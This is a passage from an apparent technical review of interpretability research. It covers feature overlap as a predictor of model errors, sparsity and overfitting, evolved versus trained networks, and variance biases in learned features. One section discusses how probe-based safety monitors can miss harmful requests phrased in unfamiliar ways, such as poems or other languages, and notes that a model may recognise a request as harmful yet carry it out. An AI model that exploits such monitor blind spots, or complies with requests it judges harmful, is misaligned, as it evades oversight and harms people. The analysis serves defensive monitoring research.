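The signal is real but weak, since a correlation of −0.21 accounts for about 4% of the variation in whether an answer is right. The paper also reports a correlation of −0.855 for the two-step questions, but this is between averages over bins of many examples, and averaging removes most of the variation between individual questions. The method can raise the share of errors in a test set, but it cannot predict with any confidence whether the model will get a particular question wrong.

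The results for two-step questions also depend on how the researchers prepare the activation vectors. These cluster by type of question, so the researchers subtract each cluster's average before measuring angles. Without this step, the correlation for Llama-3.2-3B reverses to +0.18 and the ranking does slightly worse than chance. The researchers explain that clusters differ in both typical angle and difficulty, which hides the relationship within each cluster. That is a good reason to subtract the averages, but anyone applying the method to a new task must first identify the right clusters.

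### Whether overlap causes the errors

The strongest controls come from SCAN, where the researchers know all the training data. They compared examples only within the same network, so the relationship between interference and errors could not arise simply because weaker networks have more interference. The relationship generally held among commands with the same number of concepts. In 11 of 13 settings, interference also correlated more strongly with errors than either how often the concepts appeared individually in training or how often they appeared together.

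In another control, they trained networks on identical data with different random seeds and kept the 75 that still made enough errors to study. They then tried to predict each network's errors from its own angles and from those of the other 74. If a network's angles affect its errors, they should predict those errors better than another network's angles do. On average, a network's own angles predicted its errors better than those of about 55% of the other networks, where chance would give 50%. The difference is statistically significant, but its small size implies that most of the predictive power is common to networks trained on the same data. That shared part could come from something about the commands that affects both the angles and how difficult the commands are.

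Similar controls are harder to apply to existing language models because their training data are mostly unavailable. A well-known fact, for instance, might have a more distinctive activation vector and also be easier to recall in Dutch, without the angle affecting recall.

None of the experiments changed the angle between two concepts in a trained model and checked whether its errors changed. Varying the size of the SCAN networks and their training data changed the angles, but also much else. The evidence therefore supports treating overlap as a warning sign of errors, but doesn't establish that it causes them. A direct test could edit the activation vectors for two concepts to make them more or less perpendicular, while keeping each concept as readable as before, and then test how well the model combines them.

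The direction of the findings is consistent with the factorisation theorem for image encoders, which also favours perpendicular concepts. But that theorem is about a linear readout trained by an observer, whereas the outcome here is the model's own answer. A model could answer a two-step question correctly when a probe fails to identify one of the steps, or answer incorrectly when a probe identifies both.

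### Using these tools as monitors

Anyone who uses a probe or latent to monitor a deployed model should expect inputs unlike those used to build the tool. A high score on held-out examples from the same source is weak evidence that it will work on such inputs, as the formality probe shows. A more useful test would exclude every example of certain combinations from the training set, such as harmful requests in one language or written as poems, while keeping other harmful requests and other poems. Compositional interference might help to choose which combinations to test first, although so far it has predicted only the errors of models, not those of probes.

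If the monitor misses a harmful request, one should check separately whether the model represented it as harmful. A refusal would suggest that it did and that the readout failed. Compliance is harder to interpret, because a model can represent a request as harmful and still carry it out. Retraining a probe on the missed examples could at least show that information about harmfulness is available.

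Searching for the active features of each input is not yet a simple replacement for an encoder. With 200 passes, each multiplying by the dictionary twice, the search takes about 400 times as many multiplications as one encoder pass. In the artificial tests, it clearly helped only when the dictionary was good. For a concept that can be named and labelled in advance, a linear probe takes less computation and has so far done better under distribution shift, so it is the sensible baseline for any more elaborate monitor.

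## Networks where tidy structure and good performance come apart

Many of the results so far are correlations between a network's internal structure and its performance on new inputs. These correlations are harder to interpret because a network can become sparser and generalise worse. Two networks can also produce the same output with very different internals, and a feature that a network computes perfectly can be hard to detect in its activation vectors.

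### Too few neurons for a smooth target

In lazy training, a network starts with large weights, and training hardly changes what each neuron responds to. It mostly adjusts how the network combines the neurons. In feature learning, the starting weights are small, the neurons change a lot, and many of them end up responding to the same thing. *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* (Petrini et al., 2022) shows that feature learning can generalise worse than lazy training.

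The paper uses "feature" and "sparse" differently from this report. In the paper, a "feature" is one neuron's set of input weights, and a network is "sparse" if its neurons point in only a few different directions, regardless of how many respond to a given input.

A small example shows why this kind of sparsity can do harm. Suppose the inputs are points on a circle, the correct output is 1 everywhere, and there are four training points, at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. Each neuron's activation is the cosine of the angle between its direction and the input, or 0 if that angle is more than 90°. Two neurons, at 45° and 225°, fit all four points exactly if each has an output weight of 1.41, but the network outputs 1.41 at 45° and 0 at 135°. Adding neurons at 135° and 315° and halving the weights also fits the points, and the output falls only to 0.71 between the training points.

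Weight decay penalises these two solutions equally, because the output weights add up to 2.83 in both, the smallest total that fits the points. By contrast, if a lazy network has many fixed neurons spread evenly around the circle and fits the points with the smallest sum of *squared* output weights, it uses nearly all the neurons, and its output stays between 0.98 and 1.

Petrini and colleagues extend this to random functions on a sphere in d dimensions. With n training points, the error falls roughly as 1/nᵝ. For a smooth target, they predict

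β = 2 + 2/(d − 1) for lazy training and β = 1 + 3/(d − 1) for feature learning.

In five dimensions, doubling the training data should therefore divide the error by about 5.7 with lazy training but only 3.4 with feature learning. The predicted rates are equal in two dimensions, and for rough targets they are equal in any dimension. The derivation is not fully rigorous, but simulations with a constant target in two, three and five dimensions mostly matched it. The exception was feature learning in two dimensions, and Petrini and colleagues attribute that mismatch to training that was too short.

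Feature learning does better when the target depends on only some of the input directions. For example, if an image's corner pixels are irrelevant, the neurons can learn to ignore them.

On three standard image datasets, including CIFAR-10, fully connected networks had higher test error with feature learning than with lazy training. Petrini and colleagues suspected that the feature-learning networks reacted too strongly to small, smooth distortions, which leave an image's class unchanged. They distorted test images by about one pixel on average and compared the change in output with the change caused by random noise of the same size. On all three datasets, the effect of distortions relative to noise was larger for networks trained with feature learning than for those trained lazily.

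This fits their explanation, but they did not change the sensitivity directly to see whether accuracy changed too. The result also does not hold for convolutional networks, which process small patches of an image with shared weights. Feature learning helps those networks and makes them *less* sensitive to distortions, and Petrini and colleagues say that nobody has adequately explained why.

The work shows that sparser solutions do not always generalise better. It provides less evidence about sparsity that means few features are active at once. In the circle example, a typical input activates half the neurons, whether the network has two neurons or two thousand.

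*The Impact of Activation Sparsity on Overfitting in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) measures the sparsity of activations, which is closer to that sense. In several architectures, sparsity increased shortly before the test loss started to rise. The paper also reports that when sparsity is penalised during training, networks with dense activations can avoid overfitting even after excessive training. But active neurons are not the same as active features, as the earlier rotation example showed.

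### Classes that separate and then mix again

Tighter clusters are not always better either. In *Inversion dynamics of class manifolds in deep learning reveals tradeoffs underlying generalization*, Ciceri, Cassani and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 20 hidden neurons on 8,192 images of handwritten digits, sorted into two classes. For the first 12 to 15 passes through the data, each class became more compact in the hidden layer and the two moved apart. The classes then slowly expanded and moved back towards each other, although they remained more separate than before training. The same reversal occurred on three other image collections.

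Difficult images caused the reversal. About 800 images, or 10% of the training set, were still misclassified when the reversal began, and they were largely the same images from run to run. Ciceri and colleagues call them stragglers. To classify them correctly, the network had to reduce some of the separation between the rest.

When Ciceri and colleagues removed the stragglers and retrained the network, the classes kept tightening, but the test error rose by much more than when they removed the same number of images at random. This doesn't show that the tightening caused the extra errors, because the network had also lost its hardest examples, from which it may have learned the most. When they added enough noise to the test images, removing the stragglers lowered the error.

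Random labels also eliminated the reversal, and the centres of the two classes moved steadily apart. Growing separation, like collapse, can therefore occur without generalisation.

These results are compatible with neural collapse, which Papyan and colleagues described in networks that had already fitted nearly all their training images. The reversal starts earlier, while a tenth of the training images are still misclassified.

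### Two networks that draw the same skull

Clusters and sparsity are easy to measure, but some researchers think of good internal structure more broadly. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that produce almost identical pictures in very different ways.

The pictures come from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. A small network generates each image by computing every pixel's colour from its coordinates and its distance from the centre. Visitors saw 15 images at a time and chose their favourites, and the software mutated and combined the networks behind them. Over many generations, this produced recognisable pictures, including a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

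Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into a standard layered form without changing what it computes. They then trained a second network with the same layers, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull by gradient descent. After 100,000 steps, the two networks' pictures looked the same.

Each neuron's responses across all the pixels also form a picture, so the whole computation is visible. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers, and different neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons' pictures are irregular patchworks, and the symmetry appears only in the output.

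Kumar and colleagues also performed weight sweeps, in which they gradually changed one weight and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight changes how wide the mouth opens and another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, the sweeps distort the skull without producing a meaningful change. Kumar and colleagues chose the published examples to show both networks at their best while staying representative, and released the full set as well.

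The trained network's representation has been called fractured and entangled. It is fractured because separate mechanisms handle what should be a single concept, such as the two halves of a symmetric face. It is entangled because mechanisms that should be independent affect one another, as when changing the hair colour in a generated image also changes the foliage behind it. The ideal representation is unified and factored, with one mechanism for each regularity and no interference between independent mechanisms.

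Fracture and entanglement describe how a network computes its output, not the angles between feature directions, so a network could have perpendicular features and still compute the same thing twice. Kumar and colleagues suggest that superposition is probably a consequence of fracture and entanglement. Elhage and colleagues' work on toy networks suggests a simpler cause, which is that the network has too few dimensions for its features.

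Kumar and colleagues' main hypothesis is that conventional training tends to produce fractured, entangled representations, and that these may limit large models. Where training data are scarce, a model has to apply principles it learned elsewhere, which is harder if it learned a separate version for each context. For example, GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but failed all three with chickens, ducks and geese. They expect creativity to suffer in a similar way, because a network that doesn't represent the symmetry of faces will struggle to invent a new face. Learning would suffer too, because an improvement in one context would not carry over to others.

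GPT-4 no longer makes the mistake with animals. Kumar and colleagues say this could mean that the model now has one mechanism for addition, or that it has several but has seen enough examples to answer correctly anyway. Correct answers therefore don't count against the hypothesis, even though mistakes support it, so behaviour alone is a weak test.

### What the skull leaves open

The skull experiment does not measure generalisation. The network trained on every pixel of a 256 × 256 image, so there was no held-out data. Both networks passed the only test. One could instead hide part of the picture during training and see whether a network fills it in.

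The networks were also produced in very different ways. Picbreeder's users chose among mutated versions of earlier networks, so a network had more chances to leave descendants if changes to its weights produced appealing pictures. The weight sweeps test for much the same property, which gradient descent did not select for because only the final picture counted. The comparison therefore shows that a tidier solution exists and that ordinary training did not find it, but it does not show why. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same evolutionary algorithm produced larger networks than Picbreeder did when it was given fixed pictures to match. They take this as a hint that the open-ended search mattered more than the algorithm.

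Another possible explanation is that the evolved network has few connections, while the trained one could use every connection between neighbouring layers. Kumar and colleagues tried three times to train a network with only the evolved connections, and each time it failed to reproduce the skull.

Kumar and colleagues also checked whether the trained network was organised along axes other than its individual neurons. They plotted the main directions of variation in each layer, and the network looked only slightly more organised. They then repeated the sweeps along random directions in weight space, which still distorted the image.

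It is unclear how much of this applies to large models. Treating symmetry as a general rule doesn't help a network that learns a single image of a skull, but it might help one trained on millions of faces. Kumar and colleagues raise this possibility and leave it for future experiments.

### Later tests of the hypothesis

In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) asked whether gradient descent can find tidier networks for the same pictures. They slightly changed each nonzero weight in turn and used a vision-language model to check whether the picture still showed, for example, a skull. A network's score was the share of weights that passed this check. Networks pruned with three standard methods scored 0 on all three pictures. Networks pruned by repeatedly removing near-duplicate neurons scored above 0, and the depth with the highest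 scores was different for each picture.

This suggests that wiring and depth account for part of the difference between the evolved and trained networks. However, a weight passes the test even if changing it has no visible effect, so the score measures robustness more than meaningful variation. It also does not measure performance on new inputs.

In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026), two of the hypothesis's original proponents, studied whether further training on some inputs damages a network's performance on others. In their simplest experiment, the target was y = |x|. They built one network by hand, using |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and trained others by gradient descent. They trained each network further on positive x only, lowering the target's slope from 1 to 0.25 and raising it back to 1. After 20 such cycles, they measured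 the error on negative x. The hand-built network forgot much less, provided the slope changed in small steps. It had no advantage when the temporary target was a sawtooth.

Experiments on the evolved pictures gave similar results. Lehman and Stanley trained networks to change one region of a picture, for example to open the skull's mouth and close it again, and measured the damage to the rest. The evolved networks preserved the rest of the picture better than the best gradient-trained networks found in a search over sizes and settings. When the change was an arbitrary X painted on one side of the skull, training damaged the rest of the picture in all the networks.

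The evolved network also forgot less on new targets made with an image editor. The other new targets came from changing a weight in that network itself, which might have given it an unfair advantage. Adding spare neurons to the evolved networks increased forgetting, even though the enlarged networks initially drew the same pictures. In the experiment that comes closest to changing the structure deliberately, Lehman and Stanley trained fresh networks to reproduce the distances between an evolved network's activation vectors. These forgot less than ordinary trained networks but more than the evolved ones.

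A network can fail to generalise fully without forgetting. Suppose a network computes k × (a × max(0, x) + b × max(0, −x)), with k, a and b all equal to 1. Training on positive x with small gradient steps lowers k and a to 0.5 each, which gives the new slope of 0.25 there. On the negative side, k × b falls only to 0.5, so the change carries over only partly. Reversing the training restores both sides, so the network shows no forgetting.

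A network with entirely separate weights for the two sides would also show no forgetting, although nothing it learned on one side would transfer to the other. The test can therefore detect harmful entanglement, but a fractured network can pass it. Measuring the negative side while the positive side has its new slope would show whether learning transfers between them.

*Are UFOs Real?* by Sheppard, Albalak, Lehman, Stanley and colleagues (2026) measures performance on unseen examples. While one network trains, a second learns to compress and rebuild its activation patterns. The first network is penalised for patterns that the second cannot rebuild, which is meant to favour regular patterns. Sheppard and colleagues applied this penalty to a transformer learning division modulo 97, a task on which networks generalise late. With the most effective version of the penalty, the typical run reached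 99% accuracy on unseen problems in about a twelfth of the steps needed with weight decay alone. Without weight decay, the speed-up was more than a hundredfold.

This is better evidence that structure matters for speed, though not for final accuracy, since the network with weight decay alone also reached 99%. The comparison counts the transformer's training steps but leaves out the training of the second network. The penalty may also work by discouraging memorisation, as weight decay does, in which case the regular patterns might result from early generalisation rather than cause it. The method may help less on less regular tasks.

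### Important features with little variance

These comparisons all depend on which features researchers notice inside a network, and the most visible features may not be the most important. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to compute two properties of a list of 32 binary digits, using separate outputs. The easy property was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned to compute both perfectly, even on new lists, but the easy property explained far more of the variance in the last hidden layer.

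Unequal shares of the variance need not affect accuracy. If the easy property moves the activation vector by 3 in either direction along one axis, and the hard one moves it by 1 in either direction along another, their variances are 9 and 1, or 90% and 10% of the total. A linear probe can still decode both without error.

Part of the gap arises because networks learn the easy property first. Training on the hard property first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The rest seems to arise because a network can compute a hard property in many ways. The gap disappeared when Lampinen and colleagues trained on the hard property first and also counted variance due to any pattern in its four inputs.

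Features present in 10% of the lists also explained less variance than those present in half. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that networks learn common features earlier, but some of the difference is built into the measure. The variance of a yes-or-no feature is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is how often it is present. This is 0.25 for a feature present half the time and 0.09 for one present a tenth of the time, so rarity alone cuts the variance by 64%. This bias against sparse features is a reason to distrust variance explained as a measure of whether a sparse autoencoder has captured the features that matter.

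The bias does not always favour easy features, so there is no simple way to correct for it. In images of single objects, colour took up the most variance in ordinary convolutional networks, while shape took up the most in ResNets, even though both learned colour first. With three objects in each image, colour and texture took up more variance than shape in the ResNets.

The low-variance features affected the network's answers. Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the average vectors for items with and without a property, then added it to or subtracted it from individual vectors. This could reverse the network's answer about that property for every test item without affecting its answer about the other property. Reversing the answer about the hard property required a smaller change.

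However, common methods of analysis can miss such features. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the two main directions of variation, the network was still perfectly accurate on the easy property, but it did no better than chance on the hard property until they kept at least four directions. A standard measure of similarity between networks was also misleading, because it could rate two networks that both computed hard properties as less similar to each other than either was to a network that computed only easy ones.

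A feature's share of the variance may affect later learning. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the finished networks' activation vectors, using labels that the easy and hard properties predicted equally well. When both properties were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one. If a distribution shift broke the link between the easy property and the label, these classifiers would fail, even though the vectors also encoded the hard property.

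### Changing the structure and little else

In the example with shares of 90% and 10%, multiplying the hard property's coordinate by 3 and dividing the corresponding output weights by 3 would make each property account for half the variance without changing the network's output for any input. Stretching the last hidden layer can also change the angles between feature directions, as in the French example, and the output weights can again compensate. Stretching cannot separate two inputs that share a point, so it cannot undo complete collapse.

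Neither the angles nor the variance shares in that layer can therefore determine, on their own, how well a finished network generalises. They can affect generalisation by influencing what the network learns during training, or what a new classifier later learns from it. An experiment on their effects has to change them before that learning happens.

The second case is easy to test by rescaling the features in Lampinen and colleagues' trained networks and then training the new classifiers. If the classifiers switched to the hard property once it had the larger share, the share would be responsible, because the data and the original network's answers would not have changed.

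For a whole network, the change has to happen during training, for instance through a penalty that pushes the directions for colour and shape towards right angles. All versions should start from the same weights, see the same examples and reach the same training loss. The test set should contain combinations that never appear in the training set. Researchers should check that the directions are also perpendicular on these new combinations, since the disentangled autoencoders had an orderly code only on familiar ones.

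A penalty that separates colours and shapes could also help for unrelated reasons, such as by keeping the weights small. To test for this, a control network could be trained with an equally strong penalty that imposes an arbitrary structure, such as separating randomly chosen groups of images. If accuracy on the missing combinations rose with the strength of the colour-and-shape penalty but not the control penalty, that would be good evidence that the structure itself helps. Han and colleagues ran a broadly similar experiment when they penalised clustering on CIFAR-10 and found no loss of accuracy, though they tested on new images of familiar classes rather than on new combinations.
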